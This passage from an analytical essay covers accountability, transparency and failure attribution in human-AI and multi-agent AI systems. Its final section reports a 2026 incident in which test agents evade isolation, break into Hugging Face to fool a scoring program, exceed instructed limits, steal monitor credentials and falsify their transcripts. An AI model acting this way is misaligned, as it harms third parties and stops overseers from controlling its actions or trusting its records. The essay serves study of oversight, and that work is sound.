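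Even if the subgroup result is real, the chart may not be its cause. Of the companies that list AI agents on their charts, 31% have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. But no one randomly assigned companies to list AI agents, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

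The stories that managers read also differed in more than the label. The AI tool was one they had "recently started using", while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more closely than an established one.

The increase in requests for further review can also be interpreted more favourably than it usually is. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called it "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. But under the payment rules, anyone who found fewer than half of the errors was right to ask for help, and the average manager found only about 40%. The researchers also recorded whether each manager's decision about asking for help matched their performance. On this measure, the AI employee label improved decisions in the subgroup by about 17 points. These managers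 found fewer errors, but they were also more likely to ask for a second reviewer when they needed one.

The draft of 13 March 2026 is marked preliminary and has at least one mistake. It dates the experiment to January 2025, but the registration gives January 2026, and the university's ethics board did not clear the study until December 2025. A retitled version from July 2026 reports the same 16% fall in the subgroup, according to HCAMag. Some accounts aimed at managers left out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by four members of the team, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, as if this were true of all managers. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for an MIT research group, is more accurate.

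#### What it means for lines of authority

Managers in every group had to sign off the documents, so the formal line of authority was the same throughout. The groups differed in whether the AI system appeared to have a place in that line. The experiment therefore does not show that explicit authority is harmful. A chart can accurately show that an agent drafts budgets and reports to a manager, and still give the impression that the agent can take responsibility for those budgets.

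Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, much as Singapore's guidance does. The recommendation seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because it included no group of managers who received ALEX-3's drafts and were told explicitly that they alone would answer for the errors. The natural next experiment would add such a group and tell its members beforehand that a well-informed colleague would ask how they had checked the work.

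Managers may also have good reasons to check less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models mathematically how a worker decides how much to delegate to AI and how much of its output to verify. Verifying takes effort, which the employer's standards for judging her may not reflect. In the model, even a perfectly rational worker may delegate more and check less than the employer would like, and small differences in how well people can verify the output can lead to very different behaviour. If this is what happens in offices, companies would benefit more from making checking easier or increasing the rewards for it than from changing the agent's title.

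### Seeing how a model works

The claim about architecture also implies that people will catch more of a system's mistakes if they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested this in a series of experiments on 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Some participants could see the formula that turned the features into a price, while others saw only the features and the price.

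People who saw the formula with only two features were better at predicting what price the model would give, but no better at following the model when it would have helped them. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting for the model's large mistakes. One test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. The researchers suspect information overload. Someone working through a formula may have less attention left to notice that the apartment is strange.

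This counts against the claim, because the formula was about as transparent as a model can be: short, complete, correct and simple enough for anyone to work through with a calculator. However, the result concerns prevention. Understanding the formula might still make it easier to explain afterwards why the price was wrong, which would help with attribution, but the experiments did not measure that.

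Research on more active systems is more favourable to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments in which people worked with automated agents on safety-critical tasks. They found promising evidence that transparency improves people's performance and their awareness of what is happening, without increasing their mental workload. The benefits appeared when people had to respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work.

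In an experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended two plans for each mission and ranked them. The top-ranked plan was not always the better one. Participants chose the better plan more often when the display also showed the agent's reasoning, and more often still when it showed how uncertain the agent was about the outcome. They took no longer to decide with the extra information.

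These results are compatible with those on apartment prices for at least two reasons. First, the formula showed how the model worked in general and was the same for every apartment, whereas the agent's display gave reasons for a particular plan, which the participant could compare with the alternative. Second, the experiments with agents mostly measured how well people performed across a whole set of decisions, but the finding about apartments concerns rare, large mistakes. Skitka's flight simulations show that the same aid can improve overall performance and worsen how people handle such mistakes.

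More recent research suggests that explanations can also change how much of a task people hand over to an AI system. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes measuring oversight by what people do, including how much they delegate, what they check afterwards and whether they take back control. In an exploratory analysis, people delegated more strongly when the presentation included a graph. The graph may have given them good reason to trust the system, or it may have looked convincing enough for them to stop checking, and measuring delegation alone can't distinguish the two.

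### Matching the duty and the display to the task

Accountability worked best in tasks where checking was easy. Skitka's students could check the aid against a gauge they knew was correct, so being held accountable for accuracy only had to give them a reason to look. Reviewing a budget drafted by an AI agent is harder because the reviewer has no correct figures to compare it with. The managers in the organisation-chart experiment missed more than half of the errors whichever label they saw. Telling managers they are responsible might make them try harder, but it won't give them more time or an independent source of figures.

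The best display also depends on the decision. A supervisor who has to choose between an agent's plans can use the agent's reasons for each plan and its uncertainty about each plan, while an engineer who wants to predict what a model will do will find a short formula more useful. A nurse who has to catch an infusion pump's rare but dangerous mistakes would probably get more help from a warning that today's dose is ten times yesterday's than from a full account of how the pump calculates doses.

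## Experiments with redundant software and teams of AI agents

A manager can more easily check an AI agent's budget if a second source drafts it separately and the two drafts are compared. Engineers have used such redundancy for decades, and developers now build teams of AI agents that check one another's work. Redundancy helps only if the sources make different mistakes, and researchers can measure how often they do. Researchers can also rearrange a team of agents while keeping the task and the models the same, which nobody could do with Boeing or the Windows division.

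### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. With three versions, two can outvote one that goes wrong. Airbus applied a similar idea to the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Two separately written programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

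Predictions of such a system's reliability were based on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, so that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Leveson, an engineer, later developed the STAMP accident model.

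Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They barred the students from discussing the project with one another and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs.

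At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had misunderstood the same things. They had not copied from their classmates, since the shared failures involved programs from both universities. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions.

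Researchers at UCLA who had promoted N-version programming blamed the result on poor development methods and too little testing. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led group that included one of these critics had since studied 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. They also reported that programs often failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code, so an engineer comparing the faulty lines would not have noticed any connection.

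Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on about 700 of every million inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. Had the programs failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and the researchers cautioned that their result might not extend to other software.

These programs were about as separate as programs can be, because they shared no code and their programmers worked apart. Such separation can stop a fault from spreading from one program to another, but two programmers can still make the same mistake. Shared mistakes can also mislead an investigator. If one of three versions fails, the voting record shows which one, but if two fail in the same way, they outvote the correct version, which then looks faulty in the record.

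The main practical objection used to be cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun experimenting with many versions again. However, if one model writes all three versions, they may have much more in common than programs written by students on opposite sides of a continent. A developer who wants to rely on the vote should first measure how often the versions fail together.

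### What a shared cause does to the odds

Even a small share of failures common to both channels can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose an infusion pump has two channels that can each stop an overdose, and each fails once in 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a wrong entry in a drug table that they share. The probability that both fail is then at least 5% of 1/10,000, which is 5 in a million. That is 500 times as high. In general, if each channel fails with probability *p* and a share *β* of its failures is common to both, the probability that both fail is approximately

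(1 − *β*)²*p*² + *βp*.

The first term covers coincidences and the second covers shared causes. In this example the second term is more than 500 times as large as the first, so the usual ways of improving the pump have disappointing effects:

| Design | Probability that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared causes | 1 in 100 million |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | About 5 in a million |
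| A third channel with the same shared causes | Still about 5 in a million |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, 5% shared | About 5 in 10 million |
| Two original channels, 0.5% shared | About 5 in 10 million |

Removing nine tenths of the shared causes helps as much as making both channels ten times as reliable. But for shared causes to produce no more joint failures than coincidence does, they would have to account for only about one failure in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability. Aviation regulators, for example, take "extremely improbable" to mean no more than one failure in a billion hours, and a single test aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long.

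Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design, which is a good argument for making the design visible. A diagram of two AI agents would have to include the underlying model, their shared instructions and the tools that supply data to both.

### Teams with one faulty agent

Developers often give the agents in a team different jobs, such as writing code and testing it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one agent in a team is unreliable. They ran six existing systems, two for each of three team structures, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were writing short programs, solving trick arithmetic questions, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

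The researchers corrupted one agent at a time without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make hard-to-notice mistakes, or altered its messages before they reached the other agents. By default, the second method put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message.

| Structure | How the agents work | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Several agents work on a problem, and a higher-level agent evaluates their answers | 5.5% |
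| Flat | The agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models and both kinds of corruption. The sizes of the falls are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, and these cannot average 5.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from hierarchy. In the hierarchical teams, other agents worked on the same problem as the corrupted agent, so the agent at the top could compare their answers. In the linear teams, only the corrupted agent wrote the code. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the top agent's ability to choose between answers, which is as much a benefit of redundancy as of authority.

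A hierarchy protects a team from faulty junior agents but leaves it more exposed to a faulty leader. The hierarchical teams did not test the second risk, because the agent at the top was always sound. When Huang and colleagues corrupted the agents that hand out the work in two of the other systems, performance fell further than when they corrupted the agents that carry it out. In one system, the score for writing programs was 22.0 out of 100 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

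The best evidence for explicit authority comes from an experiment with a linear team of three agents that wrote programs. The team scored 76.2 out of 100, but only 43.3 after the researchers rewrote the coder's instructions so that it introduced mistakes. The researchers then added a line to the agents' job descriptions empowering them to challenge the work they received. The score rose to 70.7, although the team's members were the same, including the faulty coder. Evidently many agents could recognise a mistake but had treated it as someone else's responsibility. An extra agent that inspected and corrected every message raised the score to 74.4, and both measures together raised it to 75.0.

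These checks can still fail. In all six systems, adding a comment that a bug had been fixed, without changing the code, could lead agents that had noticed the bug to dismiss it. An agent that accepts another agent's claim in this way isn't an independent check, wherever it appears in the system diagram.

### Independent, centralised and decentralised teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared structures on a larger scale, without planting any faults. They tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions and a similar computing budget. This made 260 combinations rather than 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the sets.

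In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator divides the work, checks the results and combines them. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate until they agree. In a *hybrid* team, there is a coordinator, but the agents can also talk to one another.

For five of the six sets, the table shows a single agent's success rate and how much better or worse each team did relative to that rate.

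| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The financial tasks are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because they involve a short series of steps. To make a stone wall, for example, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory,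 which every agent could already see. Their messages used up part of the budget, leaving less for the task. Centralised teams also did badly on the sixth set of tasks, system administration by typed commands, where they did 19% worse than a single agent.

All these teams had distinct components with known jobs, but the same structure could raise performance by four fifths or halve it. The most robust pattern was that teams rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more kinds of work. Some of the individual figures are unreliable because the samples were small. For bug fixing and system administration, each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

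#### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. It is odd that independent teams score highest, since their agents do not coordinate at all.

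The differences in success rates were much smaller. Across all the tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralised teams 46.3%, decentralised teams 47.7% and independent teams 37.0%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, while centralised and decentralised teams failed about as often as single agents. After the researchers accounted for other features of coordination, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance.

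Their analysis of error types is more useful. Agents in independent teams overlooked information they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Checks by a coordinator or a peer seem to catch this kind of mistake. But communication causes other mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, so Perrow's warning that safeguards add complexity applies here too. These mistakes occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most elaborate structure.

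*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models mathematically how an error moves through a team. In each round, an agent picks up the error from a neighbour at a rate *β* (not the *β* for shared causes) and recovers from it at a rate *δ*. A third number, *ρ*, depends on the layout of the network and is larger when the agents have more links. An error grows at first if *βρ* is greater than *δ*.

For ten agents, *ρ* is 9 if they can all message each other and 3 if they communicate only through a coordinator. If *β* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.2, an error will spread through the first team, where *βρ* is 0.45 and so exceeds *δ*, and die out in the second, where *βρ* is only 0.15. Judged by layout alone, the team with a coordinator seems safer. In the paper's experiments, however, errors quickly saturated teams with a coordinator and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. One possible reason is that agents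 accept a coordinator's messages more readily than a peer's, which would raise *β*.

This does not necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, whose coordinators checked the work before combining it. A coordinator that passes messages on without checking them lets an error reach every agent in a few steps. Neither experiment shows that a central coordinator is safe or dangerous in itself.

### Finding the agent that failed

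In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types, which Kim and colleagues group into faults in the specification, misalignment between agents and faults in verification. The classification is fairly dependable, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that many failures come from the system's design and the way its agents work together, not only from the underlying model. Developers looking for the cause of a failure therefore have reason to examine the system's structure. But the classification doesn't show that a clearer structure would have prevented those failures, because a catalogue of failed runs has the same weakness as a collection of accident reports.

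*Who&When*, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, tests how well AI models can find the agent responsible for a failed run and the step where the decisive error occurred. Human experts marked both in 184 failed runs, and a model tries to match their answers by reading the trace of each run. Models are much better at naming the agent than the step. In a later test on these cases, DeepSeek-R1 named the right agent 56% of the time and the right step 22% of the time.

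One difficulty is that *Who&When* records what each agent wrote but not what it had read. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have reasoned badly or may have received bad data, and its output alone often can't distinguish the two. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They therefore built a new one, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems, and kept the agents' inputs, their tool logs, and a description of the system and its roles. They then removed some of this information to see how much it mattered:

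| What the investigating model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, the roles or the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what the agents had read | 56% | 19% |
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |

Fuller traces improved accuracy. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative improvement in finding the right step; the absolute improvement was 13 percentage points. The second row is the closest this literature comes to a direct test of transparent architecture. The investigator found the right agent 9 percentage points less often when given the complete trace of messages but no description of the system. Some of that drop may have occurred because the researchers also removed the task description.

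Even with the full record, the investigator got the step wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy rose only to 33% when it could rerun the system from a suspicious step to see whether a change there would have prevented the failure. Some of the answers counted as wrong are also debatable, because before the human experts discussed their disagreements, their agreement score was only 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step.

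#### When more information gets in the way

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on *Who&When* tends to fall as traces get longer. An early mistake causes many later ones, and the model has trouble telling the first from the rest.

Their remedy is a filter called DuoTrace. They train a neural network on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like and how one step leads to another. The network scores each step of a failed run by how badly it fits those patterns. The filter keeps the most unusual 20% of steps, together with the steps that directly led to or followed from them, and passes only these to the model that makes the judgement. Across six methods, this improved accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the right agent and 7.7 for identifying the right step. The best combination found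 the right agent in 72% of cases and the right step in 50%.

The two findings are compatible because TraceElephant adds the information each agent had when it acted, while DuoTrace removes steps that probably have nothing to do with the failure. A company should therefore keep complete records but not expect a person or a machine to read them in full. However, DuoTrace's filter may keep unusual steps that are correct and remove mistakes that look routine before they reach the judge.

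#### Asking the agents themselves

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead had the agents that did the task investigate its failure. A separate model first reads a description of the system and lists every component that could be at fault, including software, hardware and people. Each agent reviews its own part in the run and then votes in private on which components were responsible. An agent may name several components or none. The votes are combined into one verdict.

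The researchers tested three models on 121 cases from *Who&When* and on two new environments with planted faults. In one environment, agents helped run robot-assisted walking therapy for children, and in the other, twelve agents traded on financial markets. Private voting outperformed a single outside judge in all nine comparisons, by up to 50 percentage points.

In a longer version of the procedure, the agents read one another's reports and asked questions before they voted, which made attribution less accurate. Once the agents had seen each other's suspicions, they tended to converge on the same culprit, often the wrong one, and the questions that followed did not restore the lost accuracy. Combining votes, like combining versions of a program, helps less when their errors are linked. Here, a boundary that stopped the agents from exchanging opinions improved attribution.

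The procedure does not make anyone accountable, because the agents are involved in the case they judge and can't impose consequences on anyone. A human investigator could still use their vote as a source of leads.

### How assigned roles decide the answer

These accuracy figures depend on each failure having a right answer, which depends partly on what each agent was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. A mistake that another agent is responsible for catching is not yet decisive, because the team can still recover. If that agent misses it, the benchmark marks the second agent as responsible.

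Suppose an agent preparing a customer's quotation gives a part's price as $1,200 at step 4, although the contract price is $2,100. At step 6, a second agent, whose job is to verify prices, approves the document. By this rule, the second agent is responsible and the decisive step is step 6. If the developer had asked the second agent only to correct the grammar, the first agent would be responsible and the decisive step would be step 4, even if the agents' messages and the final quotation were exactly the same.

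Zhang and colleagues describe the aim differently, as separating the initiating error from its consequences, which would point to step 4 in both cases. Both answers are valid. A developer can use the first to identify which safeguard to repair and the second to find where the problem began.

The example supports part of the claim about architecture, because nobody can apply Chen and colleagues' rule unless the roles are explicit. It also shows that whoever assigns the roles has considerable power over who is held responsible. If a company applied the rule to people and put a human reviewer at the end of every process, she would be responsible for almost every error that got through, even if she had only seconds to look at each document. A moral crumple zone could therefore arise even when the system diagram is clear. Whoever applies the rule should first ask, as Porter and colleagues would,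 whether the person or component could realistically have done the job.

### Harms with no decisive step

Some harms have no decisive step. Suppose a company can afford to spend $8,000 a day and has ten purchasing agents, each of which may spend up to $1,000 a day without approval. One morning a supplier cuts its prices, each agent sensibly responds by ordering $1,000 of stock, and the company can't pay its bills.

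If an investigator asks whether a different decision by any one agent would have prevented the failure, she will clear all ten, since the other nine would still have spent $9,000. If she looks for the point at which the failure became inevitable, she will blame the agent that placed the ninth order, even though it did the same as the first eight. By the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, all ten orders are causes, because each belongs to a set of nine that was just enough to do the harm. The three tests give different answers, and none identifies an agent that did anything wrong.

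Benchmarks mostly exclude such cases by design. *Who&When* and TraceElephant attribute each failure to one agent and one decisive step. The voting procedure of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues can identify several components, and their tests include runs with more than one fault. But the researchers planted those faults, so there was always a faulty component to find. In the purchasing example, every agent worked as intended, as did every component of the Mars Polar Lander.

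Good records can still help an investigator a great deal. She could see when each agent ordered, what information it had about the others, who set the $1,000 limit, and that the limits added up to more than the company could afford. She could also rerun the agents many times from the same starting point, since AI agents do not always act the same way twice. If the company ran out of money in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when the agents could see one another's orders, she would have good evidence that the missing information contributed. This method measures the effect of a condition, so she would not have to identify a decisive step.

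A log contains only the actions that were taken, so if no one had the job of watching total spending, it has no entry for the moment when someone should have stopped the orders. The investigator can find that gap only by comparing the log with a list of duties drawn up beforehand. The records also cannot settle how to divide the blame between the manager who set the limit, the developer who let the agents order without seeing the total, and the executive who approved the system. The company can decide that in advance by making one person accountable for total spending, and it can give her a cap that the payment system enforces.

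## Incident reports on AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

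OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program. The agents expected the program to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had apparently not included that check.

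### The intended design and the actual one

OpenAI gave each agent a separate environment and controlled its network access. But many agents needed to install software, so their environments connected to one internal service that supplied it, and many agents logged in with the same credential. Agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through this service, much as the ten agents in the earlier example could through a shared notes file.

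This could mean that boundaries are useless against agents this capable, or that these boundaries were never as clear as the diagram suggested. The separation between agents fits the second interpretation. The agents did not have to break a boundary between users to leave messages, because the service had none. According to Wijk and colleagues, it was not designed to keep its users apart, and the minimal permissions the agents needed to install software also let them leave messages.

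The first interpretation fits the boundary around the whole test environment better. OpenAI had controls there, and the agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws. After discovering a serious compromise on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable. The new service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours later. Still, this boundary also depended heavily on the shared service, which became the agents' main way out. This was a common-cause failure, because compromising one service undid the isolation of many environments. OpenAI now plans two independent layers of network isolation for risky tests, but the incident doesn't establish whether they would have stopped the agents.

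The agents' instructions also set a boundary, and this one was clear. They allowed the agents to attack only an assigned target through a specified flaw. The investigators found that many agents recorded in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One declined to take part, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but most carried on.

Training may help explain why a clear rule had so little effect. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended. One agent had to recreate a program it could not see, found a way to copy the original, and received full credit. Instructions can still make a difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were less than 1% as likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software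 that OpenAI uses in its coding product. OpenAI changed both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The agents also built their own organisation, with owners for each piece of work, assignments, holds and vetoes. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. None of these relationships appeared in OpenAI's design, so Simon's warning about formal hierarchies applies here.

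This unofficial structure sometimes restrained the agents. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea after another vetoed it. But an agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Mostly, the clear roles helped hundreds of agents divide the work of an attack, so explicit authority can make a group more effective even when its work is harmful.

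### Who could have stopped the run

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem several times before they understood what was happening:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
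| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
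| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. But when OpenAI dealt with the compromise on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company therefore resumed testing while its leaders lacked vital information that its staff had found ten days earlier.

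OpenAI does not say who received the on-call advice or who had the final say over the run. The people who could see the activity gave advice. The leaders above them could presumably have ordered a stop, but they did not know what to look for. In Leveson's terms, the feedback did not reach the controller. The managers who approved the stronger version of MCAS had much the same problem.

ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so staff could easily have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, and the on-call advice may have seemed reasonable. OpenAI says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is a fair defence of the decisions in May and perhaps June, but a weaker one for July, when responders had already found that agents controlled a service they were only supposed to use.

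Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Other agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reported. A monitor offers much less protection if the agents it watches can obtain its credentials.

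The agents could have raised the alarm, but none did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, letting agents challenge other agents' work helped the teams. OpenAI could similarly give agents a way to report problems to a person and tell them to use it, though an agent trying to cheat may not report itself.

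### Shared credentials and altered records

OpenAI had designed its network controls partly so that staff could trace what each model did on the network, but the shared credential made this harder. If 100 agents use one login, the service's access log records them all as the same user. Staff can tell that someone with the login did something, but they need other evidence to identify the agent. They also can't cancel one agent's access without cutting off the other 99.

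Even after the credential was withdrawn, agents could post under any name on the message board they had set up after the rebuild. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began adding digital signatures to their messages, and by the end of that day at least 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages.

Wijk and colleagues traced messages by searching the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the agent probably responsible for another six. This is far better than models did on *Who&When*, but finding who wrote a message is much easier than finding which step caused a failure.

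However, the agents had falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so that the record of an action did not match what had happened. The falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents had left signs of their preparations and don't seem to have tried to disguise their reasoning. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed other, more skilful falsifications.

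OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors use separate records, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. Any account of the incident that relies on transcripts is therefore somewhat uncertain, particularly about what an agent did after it had learned to falsify them. Companies should record an agent's actions from outside its environment, because a log is independent evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. They should also compare that record with at least one other source, as the investigators did when they matched messages to transcripts.

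#### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although the researchers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

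Their findings depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered that agents had falsified records only after their third visit, when they received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have missed this finding, which was one of their most important.

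The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They stand by their conclusions, though they also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

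METR had asked for much more access in its general proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. In this case, the researchers could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

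### How OpenAI came to answer for it

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that somebody had broken in. The link to OpenAI became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had also found the name of OpenAI's shared service in its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted that its agents were responsible.

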